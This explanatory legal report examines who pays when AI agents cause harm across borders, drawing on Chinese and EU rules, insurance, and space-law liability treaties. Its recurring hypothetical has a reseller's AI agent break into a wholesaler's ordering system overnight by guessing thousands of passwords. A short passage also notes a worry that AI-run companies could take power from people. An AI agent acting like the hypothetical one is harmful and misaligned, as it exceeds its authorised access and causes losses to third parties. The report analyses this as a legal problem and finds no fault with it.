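China's Supreme People's Court issued a 24-article opinion on AI disputes on 7 September 2026. The court's published text (2026) bases liability on fault unless a statute provides otherwise. To decide who was at fault, judges should consider how autonomous the system was, what precautions the developer and provider took or could have taken, and how far the user could foresee and control the harm.

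The opinion divides responsibility in other ways too:

- A provider of generative AI that ignores a victim's notice about content harming the victim's reputation or privacy can be liable. A user who deliberately induces such content can also be liable, as Xinhua's *China's top court sets rules for AI deepfakes and other disputes* (2026) explains.
- In copyright cases, "the AI generated it" is no excuse. China Youth Daily (2026) quotes Li Jian, a senior judge, as saying that liability should match each party's control and duty of care.
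- A developer that gives away open-source code and discloses its functions and risks may escape liability, according to People's Court Daily (2026).

The last rule would matter if the reseller had used a free Chinese model, because the wealthiest party might then owe nothing.

Sun Haoliang (2026), a Chinese law professor, explains that the court applies product liability to AI in physical products, such as self-driving cars, but generally requires fault for generative AI. Medical and financial uses raise the standard of care but don't remove the fault requirement. Sun also describes a rule that could help a victim with little evidence. If a party controls electronic data and refuses without good reason to produce it, the court may presume that the other side's claim about it is true. The wholesaler could use such a rule against a developer that withheld its logs, if a Chinese court had jurisdiction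 over the dispute.

### Someone inside the border to answer

A state can require a foreign developer to appoint a local representative before entering its market, even though it can't send police to the developer's office abroad. Under the EU's AI Act, developers outside the EU have had to appoint an authorised representative in the EU before putting a new general-purpose model on the market there since 2 August 2025. Developers of models that were on the market before that date have until August 2027. The duty doesn't apply to most models released under free and open-source licences, unless they are powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

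The representative must keep the model's technical documents for ten years and give them to the European Commission's AI Office on request. If it believes the developer is breaking the Act, it must resign and tell the AI Office why. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine the developer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission proposed postponing the part of the Act that contains the similar duty for high-risk systems.

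Suppose that in the invented case D is in the EU and the other three countries aren't. If the developer sells its model in the EU, it needs a representative there, and the AI Office can get documents on how the model works without asking B for help. The reseller needs no representative, because an agent that shops for pumps is neither a general-purpose model nor a high-risk system. The Act gives the wholesaler no claim for damages against the representative to recover its $2 million loss.

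EU data protection law requires many foreign companies that handle Europeans' data to appoint a local representative. But in 2021 the English High Court held in *Rondon v LexisNexis* that a claimant couldn't sue the representative for the foreign company's breaches. A representative that can't be made to pay for those breaches is useful mainly as a point of contact.

A company can also fail to appoint a representative in the EU. In 2022 Italy's regulator fined Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, €20 million and ordered it to appoint one. Regulators in France and Greece each fined it €20 million that year, and the Dutch regulator fined it €30.5 million in 2024. Clearview had no office in the EU and disputed that European law applied to it. In announcing its fine, the Dutch regulator said that the earlier fines had not changed the company's behaviour and that it was looking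 into whether Clearview's directors could be personally liable. Personal liability could matter because the directors might travel to Europe even if the company never opens an office there.

### The Product Liability Directive

A new EU Product Liability Directive can make a party in the EU pay for harm caused by a foreign manufacturer's product. It covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. The victim has to prove damage, a defect and a causal link between them, but not that anyone was careless. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can also claim from the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative. If neither exists, a company that stores and ships the product may be liable. If there is no such company either, a distributor or online marketplace may be liable in some circumstances.

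The wholesaler can't recover anything under this directive, because only human beings can claim under it and the wholesaler is a company. Lost sales also don't count as damage, and nobody imported the reseller's agent, which ran on a server in C and reached D over the internet.

A homeowner in D would do much better. Suppose Marta buys a home-maintenance agent from the same developer in B. The agent misreads a sensor and switches off the pump in her cellar, and the flood does €60,000 of damage. She can sue an importer or representative in D, where she won't need a foreign court to enforce the judgment. If the defendant disobeys a court order to disclose relevant evidence, the court must presume that the product was defective. This presumption resembles the Chinese one, but the resulting liability doesn't require fault.

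When software is downloaded, a victim may have few defendants to sue in the EU. If Marta bought the agent directly from the developer's website, there is no importer and no warehouse handled it, so the representative that the developer appointed under the AI Act might be the only defendant there. The directive defines a representative broadly, as someone with a written mandate to carry out specified tasks for the manufacturer, so a court could well hold that this one qualifies. If courts do, representatives will probably ask foreign developers for a deposit or proof of insurance before agreeing to act.

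The directive also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. But a company that builds such software into a product it sells can be liable for the software's defects, so Marta could still have a company to sue if the model was free.

### Taking a judgment abroad

The wholesaler is left with an ordinary lawsuit against the reseller. If A and D were both in the EU, a judgment from D would be enforceable in A without a special procedure. Elsewhere, A's courts would apply their own tests. English courts, for example, traditionally enforce a foreign judgment for money only if the defendant was present in the foreign country when the case began or agreed to its courts' jurisdiction. The reseller met neither condition, and the damage its agent did in D would not be enough under this test.

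A 2019 treaty, the Hague Judgments Convention, was meant to make court judgments easier to enforce abroad. Its members include the EU and Britain, and the United States had signed but not ratified it by the end of 2025. For accidents and similar wrongs, it covers only death, physical injury and damage to tangible property, and only when the act that directly caused the harm took place in the country where the court sits. The wholesaler's claim is for lost sales, and the agent acted from a server in C on instructions from A. The convention would therefore probably not oblige A to enforce the judgment, unless the reseller argued the case in D's court without objecting to its jurisdiction.

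The wholesaler would be wiser to sue in A from the start, because a court there can seize the reseller's assets directly. But if the lawsuit costs $60,000 and the reseller has only $40,000, the wholesaler will lose money even if it wins. Regulators have even more trouble collecting abroad, because courts traditionally refuse to enforce another state's fines.

### Keeping one person responsible while software steers

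The law could take one of three broad approaches: leave liability with people and companies, give agents a limited legal personality with assets of their own, or require insurance regardless of who is at fault.

The International Maritime Organization takes the first approach, as do California, the ICO and China's top court. It scheduled a voluntary code for autonomous ships for adoption in May 2026 and plans a compulsory version for 2032. Its committees agreed that every such ship must have a human master, regardless of how much of the steering is automated. The master may work from a control room ashore but must be able to intervene. Several masters may take turns during a voyage, but only one may be in charge at any time.

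An operator of AI agents could likewise name one person who is responsible for them at each moment and can stop them. In the reseller's case, one of the two partners would have had to be reachable at 2:14 a.m. This would cost the operator little money and prevent colleagues from each claiming the other was in charge.

But naming a responsible human doesn't necessarily give that person effective control. A master can watch a ship for an hour and still change course in time, whereas the reseller's agent tried thousands of passwords while its owners were asleep. Someone nominally in charge of ten thousand agents would mostly be there to take the blame. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". The master of a ship registered in Panama might also work from a control room in another country, where Panama cannot make arrests.

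Keeping people liable is very useful because they can change how an agent works. A developer can add safeguards, and an operator can restrict what the agent may do. This approach works badly when the responsible person has no money, or when everybody took reasonable care and the harm happened anyway.

### Should an agent have its own legal personality?

The European Parliament suggested in 2017 that the most sophisticated autonomous robots might eventually become "electronic persons" that would have to compensate for the damage they cause. More than 150 experts signed an open letter against the idea in 2018, and the Parliament rejected legal personality for AI in 2020.

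*How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of legal person that this debate often confuses. A company is a fictional legal person, which lawmakers create to organise relations between people. A human being is a natural legal person, whose rights rest on facts about human nature, such as dignity. Giving an agent a company-like status so that it can hold a compensation fund therefore doesn't imply that it deserves human rights. Alexander and colleagues find that the law treats AI systems as objects wherever it has ruled on the matter. They think this may be manageable for today's liability cases but will cause more contradictions as AI systems become more autonomous and humanlike.

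Arbel and colleagues propose the A-corp, a company-like entity with assets that can be taken to pay a penalty. Its human owners could still be liable for harm they could reasonably have prevented. One objection that Arbel and colleagues consider is that companies run by AI could gradually take power away from people.

Making an agent a legal person helps victims only to the extent that the agent has assets to pay them. A legislature could require each such agent to hold $2 million, enough to pay the wholesaler, but a two-person firm couldn't afford to run one. Insurance is the obvious way for small firms to spread such a large risk, and it works whether or not the agent is a legal person.

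### Would insurers cover agents?

Compulsory insurance for agents would pay victims even when the operator is broke, as the insurance required of oil tankers does. The chief precedent on land is car insurance. Under Europe's Green Card system, which dates from around 1950, a driver hit by a foreign car can claim from a bureau in their own country. That bureau pays the driver and recovers the money through its counterpart in the other driver's country. If A and D belonged to such a system for agents, the wholesaler would never have to find or sue an insurer in A.

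Insurers have cautiously started to sell cover for AI. Munich Re, a large German reinsurer, has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian company, began selling a policy, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that covers losses when AI tools fail. The same year a start-up called the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company raised $15 million to test and insure AI agents. But Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI from January 2026. Insurers are evidently willing to cover some businesses after examining their systems, but this is weak evidence that they would cover every operator legally required to buy a policy.

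Insurers have good reason to hesitate, because many AI agents could fail at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 operators, each with a 1% chance of causing a $100,000 loss in a given year. If the accidents are independent, the insurer expects to pay $1 million a year, with a standard deviation of about $315,000. But if all the operators use the same model, one faulty update could make all their agents fail together. In the extreme case, the insurer has a 99% chance of paying nothing each year and a 1% chance of paying $100 million. The average is still $1 million a year, but the insurer needs far more capital. Ship insurers face less of this risk because one mistake rarely sinks all the ships they cover. A law could cap the total that insurers pay for any single fault and make developers contribute to a fund for the rest, as oil companies do for large spills.

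Premiums also may not make operators careful. Suppose that each year one in 1,000 operators like the reseller causes a $2 million loss, and that good safeguards cut this to one in 5,000. If the insurer adds 40% to expected losses for its own costs, safeguards would lower the annual premium from $2,800 to $560. The $2,240 saving would justify safeguards that cost $300 a year but not ones that cost $3,000. The insurer could refuse to cover operators without safeguards, but this would work only if it had the expertise to check them and the reseller couldn't buy cover from a less strict insurer.

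Existing insurance policies may not help foreign victims. The standard American general liability policy covers some harm abroad, but usually only if the victim sues in the United States, its territories or Canada. A compulsory insurance scheme would have to forbid such restrictions and let victims claim directly from the insurer.

Insurance combined with liability for people and companies is the best of these options for agents that can spend money or log in to other people's systems. The operator would buy the basic policy, and the developer would be liable for defects in its model. Insurers could recover their payments from whoever was careless, which would give both some reason to be careful. Giving the agent legal personality adds little while an identifiable company is still responsible for it.

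### What could a court arrest?

When nobody is insured and the operator stays hidden, a victim may want to seize whatever the agent uses. American courts already hear cases against objects, such as *United States v. 422 Casks of Wine*. Alexander and colleagues stress that such a case doesn't treat the wine as a person, and that the ruling binds everyone with an interest in the property. In 2020 the American government used the same procedure against about 69,370 bitcoin from Silk Road, an illegal online marketplace, and eventually won them.

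| Target | Who would have to act | What the victim could gain |
|---|---|---|
| Cryptocurrency wallet | The exchange that holds the coins, or whoever has the private key | Money, if any is left |
| Bank or payment account | The bank or payment company | Money, within the reach of the court |
| Credential | The company that issued it | Nothing to sell, but the agent loses access to services that require it |
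| Rented computing time | The host | At most a small refund, though the instance stops |

A crypto wallet is the closest equivalent to a ship, because it can hold value and its owner may come forward to get it back. In 2022 the English High Court let Fabrizio D'Aloia, who said he had lost cryptocurrency to fraudsters, serve court papers on them by sending a digital token to their wallets, much as a warrant is fixed to a ship's mast. Serving the papers didn't recover the money, and his later claim against an exchange failed in 2024 because he couldn't prove that his coins had gone there. A court order may achieve nothing if an agent's operator keeps the private key and no exchange or issuer can freeze the coins.

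Taking away an agent's credentials and computing time can help stop it, but they are poor security for a $2 million claim. The reseller might have $50 of prepaid credit with its host. An operator might pay more to recover an agent's stored memory, such as years of customer records and negotiating history, but only if the operator had kept no copy.

A court would also need a law that gives accident victims a claim on these assets, and jurisdiction over the assets or the company controlling them. In the invented case, the wholesaler would again have to ask a foreign court for help, but it could do so before it knew the reseller's name.

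## How does space law make a state answer for a private object?

If a private satellite falls on a foreign warehouse, the warehouse owner's government can demand compensation from a government involved in the launch. The claim does not depend on whether the satellite company is solvent or can be found. States agreed to this unusual arrangement in the 1960s and 1970s, when governments carried out almost all launches, and have hardly ever used it since.

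### What the treaties require

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids any state to claim territory in space, so a state's law has to follow the object or the people who control it. Three articles, in the texts that the United Nations (2002) published together, make states answerable:

- Article VI makes each state responsible for its "national activities" in space, including those of private companies. The "appropriate" state must authorise private activities and supervise them continuously.
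- Article VII makes a launching state liable for damage that the object does to another state or its people. A launching state is one that launches the object, procures its launch, or provides the territory or facility for it.
- Article VIII lets the state that registers an object keep jurisdiction and control over it in space, much as a flag state does over a ship on the high seas.

International law normally holds a state responsible for a private company's conduct only in limited circumstances, such as when the state directed it. In *Technology and the Unique Challenges of Applying Law*, the space lawyer Frans von der Dunk traces space law's stricter rule to an assumption that only a few governments would ever have the technology to reach space, and that they would therefore understand any private project well enough to control it. He now doubts this, because private companies have hired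 so many of the best engineers that regulators may struggle to judge their plans.

Under the Liability Convention of 1972, a launching state is absolutely liable for damage on the Earth's surface or to aircraft in flight, so the victim's government has to show only the damage and whose object caused it. If one space object damages another in orbit, the launching state pays only if it, or someone for whom it is responsible, was at fault. Von der Dunk explains the difference by noting that people on the ground may lack the technology to work out why a satellite fell, whereas two spacefaring states seemed roughly equal.

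The Registration Convention of 1975 requires a launching state to enter each space object in a national register and to give the UN the object's launch date and place, orbit, general function, and registration number or other designator. If an object has several launching states, they choose which of them registers it. The UN's register is public, but it doesn't have to include the owner's name, because a victim's government claims compensation from a state.

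### A fuel tank falls on a warehouse

In a hypothetical case, a company in country P builds a weather satellite. P licenses and registers it, and accepts that it procured the launch. A rocket company launches the satellite from country Q, so P and Q are both launching states. Six years later the satellite falls out of orbit, and a fuel tank destroys a $12 million warehouse in country R.

R identifies the tank with help from a state that has tracking radar. The Registration Convention obliges such states to help as far as feasible. R then has a year to present its claim through diplomatic channels. It doesn't have to prove carelessness, and the warehouse's owner doesn't have to sue anyone first. P and Q are jointly and severally liable, so R can demand the whole $12 million from either, and it chooses Q, the richer of the two.

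Q pays R and asks P to contribute. They had agreed before the launch that P would bear 75% of any claim, so P repays Q $9 million. P's licence lets it recover up to $5 million from the satellite company, whose insurer pays. In the end, the insurer pays $5 million, P's taxpayers $4 million and Q's taxpayers $3 million. Without the agreement, Q could still have claimed from P, but the convention has no formula for dividing liability for a joint launch.

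R's position depends heavily on what the debris hits:

| Damage | Claim under the Liability Convention |
|---|---|
| Warehouse in R | R doesn't have to prove fault |
| R's airliner in flight | R doesn't have to prove fault |
| R's satellite in orbit | R must prove fault |
| House of a citizen of Q | No claim against Q, because the convention excludes a launching state's own nationals |

The warehouse's owner can't bring the claim personally, and R's government may not want a dispute with Q. The owner could sue in Q's courts instead, but while that case continues, R can't claim under the convention for the same damage.

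Q might also refuse to pay. After a year of failed negotiations, either government can ask for a three-member commission, with one member from each side and a chair they choose together. If Q appoints nobody, the chair can decide alone. But the decision binds Q only if both governments have agreed that it will. Otherwise it is a recommendation that they must consider in good faith.

### Cosmos 954: half the claim

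On 24 January 1978 Cosmos 954, a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor on board, broke up over Canada. It scattered debris over parts of the Northwest Territories, Alberta and Saskatchewan, some of it lethally radioactive. Canadian teams searched for and removed debris until October, at a cost of nearly C$14 million.

Canada claimed C$6,041,174.70, according to the statement of claim in JAXA's *Settlement of Claim between Canada and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1981). Schwartz and Berlin (1982), in *After the Fall*, explain that Canada left out interest, the cost of American help, and what it would have spent on staff and equipment anyway. In April 1981 the Soviet Union agreed to pay C$3 million, about half the claim and a fifth of the total cost.

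This case was easy on the points that usually defeat victims. The Soviet Union had told the UN about the launch and admitted that the debris was its own, and Canada didn't have to prove fault. The harder question was whether a clean-up bill counted as damage. Canada argued that it had a duty to limit the harm, and that radioactive debris had damaged property by making land unfit for use. The settlement left this question open. Schwartz and Berlin note that the Soviet Union did not expressly admit legal liability in it.

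### Iridium and Cosmos: no claim

On 10 February 2009, Iridium 33, a working satellite owned by an American company, collided about 785 kilometres above Siberia with Cosmos 2251, a Russian satellite that had been dead since about 1995. According to The Space Review's *Iridium 33 and Cosmos 2251 three years later*, Russia blamed Iridium for not moving its satellite and pointed out that no law had required Russia to dispose of a dead one. Iridium replied that it had no duty to avoid the collision, even if it had known the collision was coming.

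The convention doesn't define fault. In *Too-Close Encounters of the Third-Party Kind* (2009), von der Dunk starts from the ordinary legal meaning, which implies that someone could have acted differently. Iridium could have moved its satellite if it had received a precise warning, but Russia could not move Cosmos 2251. Taken literally, that meaning puts the blame on Iridium because its satellite still worked, which he regards as counter-intuitive. Iridium's defence was that it had no reliable warning. Public American data had predicted that the satellites would miss each other by 584 metres, with a margin of error of several kilometres.

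It was also unclear which states could claim from each other. The United States had not registered Iridium 33, and could argue that an American company's purchase of a launch did not make the American government a launching state. Russia had launched the satellite from Baikonur in Kazakhstan, which made Russia and Kazakhstan launching states. Russia would therefore have been claiming for damage by an object it had launched itself. Von der Dunk concludes that the convention would not have covered such a claim.

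No state pursued a claim over the 2009 collision between an Iridium satellite and a Russian one, according to LiveLaw's *Liability Without Accountability*. Iridium had a spare satellite, and Russia had lost only a defunct one. The debris could still hit another country's satellite decades from now. That country would not need to show which of the two satellites the fragment came from, but it would have to prove who was at fault in 2009.

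### What so few cases can show

One settlement and one collision without a claim are too few cases to show how often victims would be compensated. Cosmos 954 belonged to the Soviet government, so the settlement did not test whether a state would pay for damage caused by a private company's satellite.

The lack of claims for damage on the ground probably reflects a lack of damage. Schwartz and Berlin cite a 1979 newspaper report that counted at least 45 cases in which fragments of one country's rockets and satellites had turned up in another. The only known casualty was a Cuban cow. When the American space station Skylab scattered debris over Australia that year, NASA's chief lawyer promised that the United States would pay for any damage, but Australia submitted no claim.

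The evidence from orbit is more discouraging, because the 2009 collision destroyed a working satellite but led to no claim. Chen, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *New Avenues of Space Sustainability*, think fault liability barely works there, because investigators rarely have the tracking data to prove which object and operator caused the damage.

### How the bill reaches the company

The treaties have had a clearer effect on national law. A government that may have to pay for a company's accident has good reason to inspect the company's plans and demand insurance before a launch. Dempsey, in *National Laws Governing Commercial Space Activities*, lists protecting public treasuries from liability among the reasons why states have passed space laws. Chen and colleagues describe how three of them divide the risk:

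| Country | What the company bears | What the state bears |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Insurance of up to about $500 million, or the most the market offers | Covered claims above that, up to $1.5 billion adjusted for inflation |
| United Kingdom | Up to €60 million for a standard mission | Claims above the company's limit |
| France | Strict liability up to a set limit | Claims above the limit |

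A shipowner's limit reduces what victims can collect from the owner, which is why Spain recovered far less than it lost in the *Prestige* spill. A space company's limit mostly determines how much taxpayers in its own country pay, because a foreign government can still claim the full loss from the launching state. This is better for foreign victims, but it gives the company less reason to prevent a very large accident, so licence conditions have to supply the missing incentive.

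Regulators can enforce those conditions before launch, when a company still needs their permission. Since September 2024, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses satellites' use of radio, has required many satellites in low orbits to leave orbit within five years of ending their missions. The old guideline was voluntary and allowed 25 years. Like the rule that oil tankers must have separate ballast tanks, the FCC's rule lets officials examine a design in advance, but they still have to check that the satellite comes down.

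National laws don't cover every company for which a state might have to answer. In 2009 von der Dunk pointed out that American launch law licensed companies that launched rockets or ran launch sites, but not a company that only bought a launch abroad and operated the satellite. That company needed a radio licence, but the licence did not require it to cover international liability claims.

### Do companies shop for lenient states?

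*Towards 'Flags of Convenience' in Space?* (von der Dunk, 2012) raised the possibility that private companies would look for cheap space licences as shipowners look for cheap flags. A state has less to gain from offering cheap licences than cheap flags. A ship registry can collect fees and let a troublesome ship move to another flag, but a launching state remains liable for as long as the object exists, even if the company moves or sells the satellite. Only a very poor state, or one that doesn't expect to pay for any damage, would find a small fee worth that risk.

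The best evidence that companies shop among states comes from radio frequencies, which governments register for them through a UN agency, the International Telecommunication Union. The Conversation's *Over the past six years governments proposed launching over one million satellites* reports that the company E-Space was behind filings for 337,320 satellites through Rwanda and 116,640 through France, though its chief executive spoke of "at least 30,000" satellites. Another operator, OneWeb, filed through three countries. These companies evidently choose where to file, but the filings don't show that they were looking for weak safety rules.

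Tax is another motive. Forrester (2019), in *Luxembourg wins new satellite player*, says the satellite operators SES, Intelsat and Kleos Space are in Luxembourg because of its tax benefits.

A company can also try to avoid its regulator by launching abroad. In January 2018 Swarm Technologies, an American start-up, sent four tiny satellites into orbit on an Indian rocket after the FCC had refused permission, partly because they might be too small to track. The company later agreed to pay $900,000. The Indian launch site had not stopped the satellites, but the FCC still had leverage because Swarm was in the United States and wanted American licences for its future satellites.

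Regulators have similar power over foreign companies because they control access to customers. The International Center for Law & Economics, an American policy group, notes that foreign operators must meet FCC requirements to enter the US market. The EU is considering a Space Act that would also affect companies outside its borders. A compromise text from March 2026 includes rules on circumvention and on when to accept foreign regulation as equivalent. Oh Lam (2026), in *Space-Based Data Providers in the EU and U.S*, found that these rules could leave those companies uncertain about their duties.

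### How many objects are missing from the register?

States have registered about 85% of all satellites, probes and other spacecraft, according to UNOOSA's *United Nations Register of Objects Launched into Outer Space*. The European Space Agency (ESA, 2026) counts about 28,570 satellites placed in Earth orbit since 1957. If the same percentage applies to them, more than 4,000 are missing from the register. Some registrations are probably just late. The United States, for example, sent in its data for May and June 2025 at the end of that September.

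A launching state remains liable even if the object isn't registered, because its liability depends on the launch. But without a registry entry, the launching state is harder to identify, and no state has the jurisdiction that Article VIII gives to the state of registry.

A registry entry doesn't always settle who is liable either. In the United Nations' *Information furnished in conformity with the Convention on Registration of Objects* (2025), the United States says it is "not necessarily a launching State" for each object it registers. This is awkward because the convention defines the state of registry as a launching state. But the disclaimer does put more satellites on the public register, since a government that feared accepting liability might otherwise leave them off.

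### When software steers the spacecraft

SpaceX reported that its Starlink satellites made 148,696 collision-avoidance manoeuvres from June to November 2025, about 800 a day. Starlink relies heavily on automation to plan them. Suppose the software on two companies' satellites detects the same danger, and both satellites move into the same path and collide. Each move might have been sensible if the other satellite had stayed where it was.

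Launching states are absolutely liable for damage that wreckage causes on the ground, regardless of who or what was steering. For damage in orbit, the claimant must show the fault of a state or of "persons for whom it is responsible". Because software is not a person, one approach is to look for carelessness by the people who designed, tested or supervised it, but this could leave the victim with nothing if they all took reasonable care. The alternative is to treat the software's mistake as the operator's own, which helps the victim but moves the rule closer to absolute liability.

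Von der Dunk finds no technical standard in the convention for judging whether an operator has done enough to avoid fault. He considers it an open question whether space law will be adequate once AI makes the important decisions. *Balancing Innovation and Responsibility* (2024), a report by a working group of the International Institute of Space Law, looks to aviation and maritime law for liability models, but the report isn't the institute's formal position.

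Better records would help under either approach. *Space AI* (2025) recommends setting out what a system may do by itself, when it must call a human, and what evidence it must keep. Operators could also cryptographically sign their planned and completed manoeuvres without sharing all their data. States could then agree to presume fault when an operator can't produce these records, much as the EU's product liability rules presume a defect when a defendant withholds evidence. An operator that produced them might still escape liability, but the claimant would know what the software had done.

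### Data centres in orbit

Several companies want to put AI computing in orbit, where solar power is plentiful. Starcloud, an American start-up, launched a satellite with an Nvidia H100 AI chip in November 2025. That month Google announced plans to launch two prototype satellites by early 2027. In January 2026 SpaceX asked the FCC for permission to launch up to one million data-centre satellites. E-Space's filings suggest that such numbers are a poor guide to what a company will build, but even 2% of SpaceX's figure would exceed the roughly 15,800 satellites now working.

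An orbital data centre would be a space object, so it would have at least one launching state and should have a state of registry. Moving computers into orbit would therefore not put them beyond the law. If the host in country C moved the pump reseller's server to a satellite registered in C, C would keep jurisdiction over it. The treaty would also require C to authorise and supervise the host's activities in space, a duty C doesn't have for a data centre on the ground. The treaty doesn't specify whether that duty extends to what the host's customers run on the computers.

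Investigators could not visit the satellite, but they could go to the host's offices and ground stations. The host would be harder to investigate if its offices were in one country, its ground stations in another and its satellite on a third country's register, because police would need help from several governments.

The wholesaler in D would probably get no compensation under the Liability Convention. The convention covers death, injury, and loss of or damage to property, and its drafters had physical accidents in mind. Lost sales fit that definition poorly, and a satellite probably does not "cause" the damage when an agent running on it guesses passwords on Earth. If the same satellite fell on the wholesaler's warehouse, D's government could claim the cost of the building without proving fault.

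## Could states be made to answer for AI agents run from their territory?

No treaty like the Liability Convention covers an AI agent that runs on a server in a state's territory. Under general international law, the victim's government has to show either that the agent acted on that state's behalf or that the state carelessly let someone use its territory to do harm.

### When a government is behind the agent

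A state is responsible for what its ministries and armed forces do, and for what private people do on its instructions or under its direction or control. If A's intelligence service had told the pump reseller to break into the wholesaler's ordering system, A would be responsible for the break-in even if software chose the passwords.

Control is hard to prove, however. In 1986 the International Court of Justice found that the United States had trained, armed and financed the contra rebels in Nicaragua. It still held that this support did not make the United States responsible for the rebels' abuses of civilians, because the evidence did not show that the United States controlled the operations in which the abuses occurred. A government that merely lets a company rent a server is much less involved. *Governing AI Agents Globally*, a Just Security article by staff of the non-profit Partnership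 on AI, accordingly finds that the actions of AI agents are not directly attributable to a state.

*Treaty-Following AI* proposes that governments build their AI agents to follow agreed treaties. That might prevent some breaches by governments, but it would not affect a private firm that buys pumps.

### How careful must a state be?

In 1946 mines in Albanian waters damaged two British destroyers in the Corfu Channel. In 1949 the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible because it must have known about the mines and had given no warning, though the court did not find that Albania had laid them. Lawyers call a state's duty of care in such cases due diligence. *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace* (2026), from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, draws two conditions for this duty from the judgment. The state must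 know of a potential harm coming from its territory, and reasonable action must be able to prevent or reduce it.

The duty can cover harm done by private companies. In the *Trail Smelter* case, fumes from a privately owned Canadian smelter damaged farmland in Washington State, and Canada had to pay. But Canada had agreed to arbitration, and the tribunal could trace the fumes to a single plant.

The duty is much weaker for computers. In 2015 a UN group of government experts agreed that states should not knowingly let others use their territory for internationally wrongful acts online, but the norm is voluntary. A 2021 report added that a state that is aware of such an act, or has been "notified in good faith" of one, should take reasonable and feasible steps to stop it, but has no duty to monitor everything on its networks. Governments disagree about whether international law already makes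 this duty binding.

None of this would help the wholesaler. The agent attacked in a single night, and C heard about it only when the police in D asked for help. D would have a better case if the agent had kept attacking for three weeks after D had given C the host's name. Even then, C could reply that the norm is voluntary, or that one company's lost sales are not serious enough. UNIDIR lists how much harm is required among the unsettled questions.

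The International Law Commission took up due diligence as a general topic in 2025. In *Statement by Mario Oyarzábal on the First Report on Due Diligence*, Oyarzábal (2026), a member of the Commission, wants it to examine what a state "ought to have known" and points out that better technology raises the standard. He also wants the standard to take account of each state's resources. An "ought to have known" test would close a loophole, since a test of actual knowledge rewards governments that avoid finding out. But a government that had to know what every rented server was doing would need to watch every customer, including dissidents who rent servers under other names. The Commission is unlikely to settle the matter soon. Oyarzábal notes that the International Law Association, another body of lawyers, gave up its own study of due diligence because it couldn't find a workable method.

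Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that states already have a legal obligation to regulate AI that might cause human extinction. They rely on the right to life and on the precautionary principle, which holds that scientific uncertainty doesn't excuse a failure to prevent grave harm. They accept that lawyers still debate exactly what the principle requires. Even if they are right, a duty to prevent extinction would not entitle anyone to compensation for smaller losses, such as nine days of pump sales.

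### Which state would count as the launching state?

Space law makes every launching state liable for damage on the ground regardless of fault, so it doesn't matter whether the state took enough care. A similar rule for AI agents would first have to specify which state is liable.

| Liable state | Closest role in a space launch | Argument for choosing it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (operator) | Procures the launch | It can punish the firm that chose the task | The operator may be hidden, or A may be too poor to pay |
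| B (developer) | None, since building a satellite doesn't make a country a launching state | It can make the developer fix the model | It would pay for customers all over the world, and it can't recall open weights |
| C (host) | Provides the territory or facility | It can stop the instance and save the logs | The agent can move to another host in minutes |

Following the space treaties closely would make A and C liable but not B, although B has the company with the most money and the most influence over how agents behave. The rule could instead make all three jointly liable, so that D could collect the $2 million from whichever it chose. But A, B and C would probably not know that they had an agent in common until D claimed compensation, so they could not agree on their shares beforehand, as countries that launch a satellite together can.

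D would also have to prove its claim. International Law Blog's *artificial intelligence causation and state responsibility in cyberspace* (2026) separates two questions a court would ask. The first is whether the harm would have happened without the conduct, and the second is whether the connection is direct and foreseeable enough to justify responsibility. If a competent technician could have unlocked the wholesaler's system in two days instead of nine, the agent might have directly caused only about $440,000 of the loss.

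A launching-state rule could make evidence harder to get. The best proof is in the host's logs in C, and C would have to pay if the logs confirmed D's claim, so it would have a reason to withhold them. When a fuel tank falls from space, by contrast, the evidence lands in the victim's country. The *Corfu Channel* judgment offers a partial remedy. The court allowed Britain to rely more freely on circumstantial evidence because Albania controlled the direct evidence. States could likewise agree to presume that the agent ran in C if C failed to produce the logs.

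### Why governments accepted this for rockets

According to ESA, the Soviet Union proposed in 1962 that only states should carry out space activities. Western governments wanted to leave room for companies, and the compromise allowed private activity but made states responsible for it. States took on little extra liability at the time, because governments launched nearly all the rockets and would mostly be paying for their own accidents. Launches were also visible from far away and took months to prepare, which gave officials time to refuse permission.

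AI agents differ in each respect. Private companies make and run most of them, and an operator can start a thousand within hours without telling anyone. A government that accepted liability for them would be responsible for harm caused by operators it didn't know, whose work it had never seen.

Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, finds considerable support among legal scholars for compensating people harmed by AI without proof of fault, but much less for having the state pay all the compensation. The main objection is that companies would keep the profits while the public covered the losses, and would be less careful as a result. The exceptions are cases where the government is closely involved, such as when it deployed the system itself or let a company test it under a special programme.

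Tran considers nuclear power a possible model. A 1957 American law required reactor operators to buy roughly $50 million to $65 million of private insurance, and the federal government covered larger losses. This keeps the first and most likely costs with the industry. But the government could count its reactors and inspect each one, and it wanted the electricity enough to justify the subsidy.

A rule that made states liable only for ignoring warnings would be more realistic than either. Suppose D sends C a credible complaint, and C has two days to make the host save its logs and stop the agent. If C does nothing, it pays for any later damage, and for the earlier damage too if the logs disappear. C could avoid all liability by acting on such complaints in time, without monitoring anyone. The rule would not have prevented the wholesaler's loss, but it would have given C a good reason to name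 the reseller.

### Certifying countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes using trade instead of liability. An International AI Organization would certify countries, rather than companies, for meeting minimum standards of AI oversight, and national regulators would continue to deal with the companies. This should reassure countries with leading AI firms, which would fear that visits by foreign inspectors might expose their secrets. Chesterman (2021) had earlier considered an international AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites.

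Countries in the scheme would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries. They could also stop exporting specialised chips to those countries. To get certified, a country might have to write these bans into its own law. The bans would then apply automatically unless governments acted together to stop them, so enforcement would not depend on the joint action usually needed to start sanctions.

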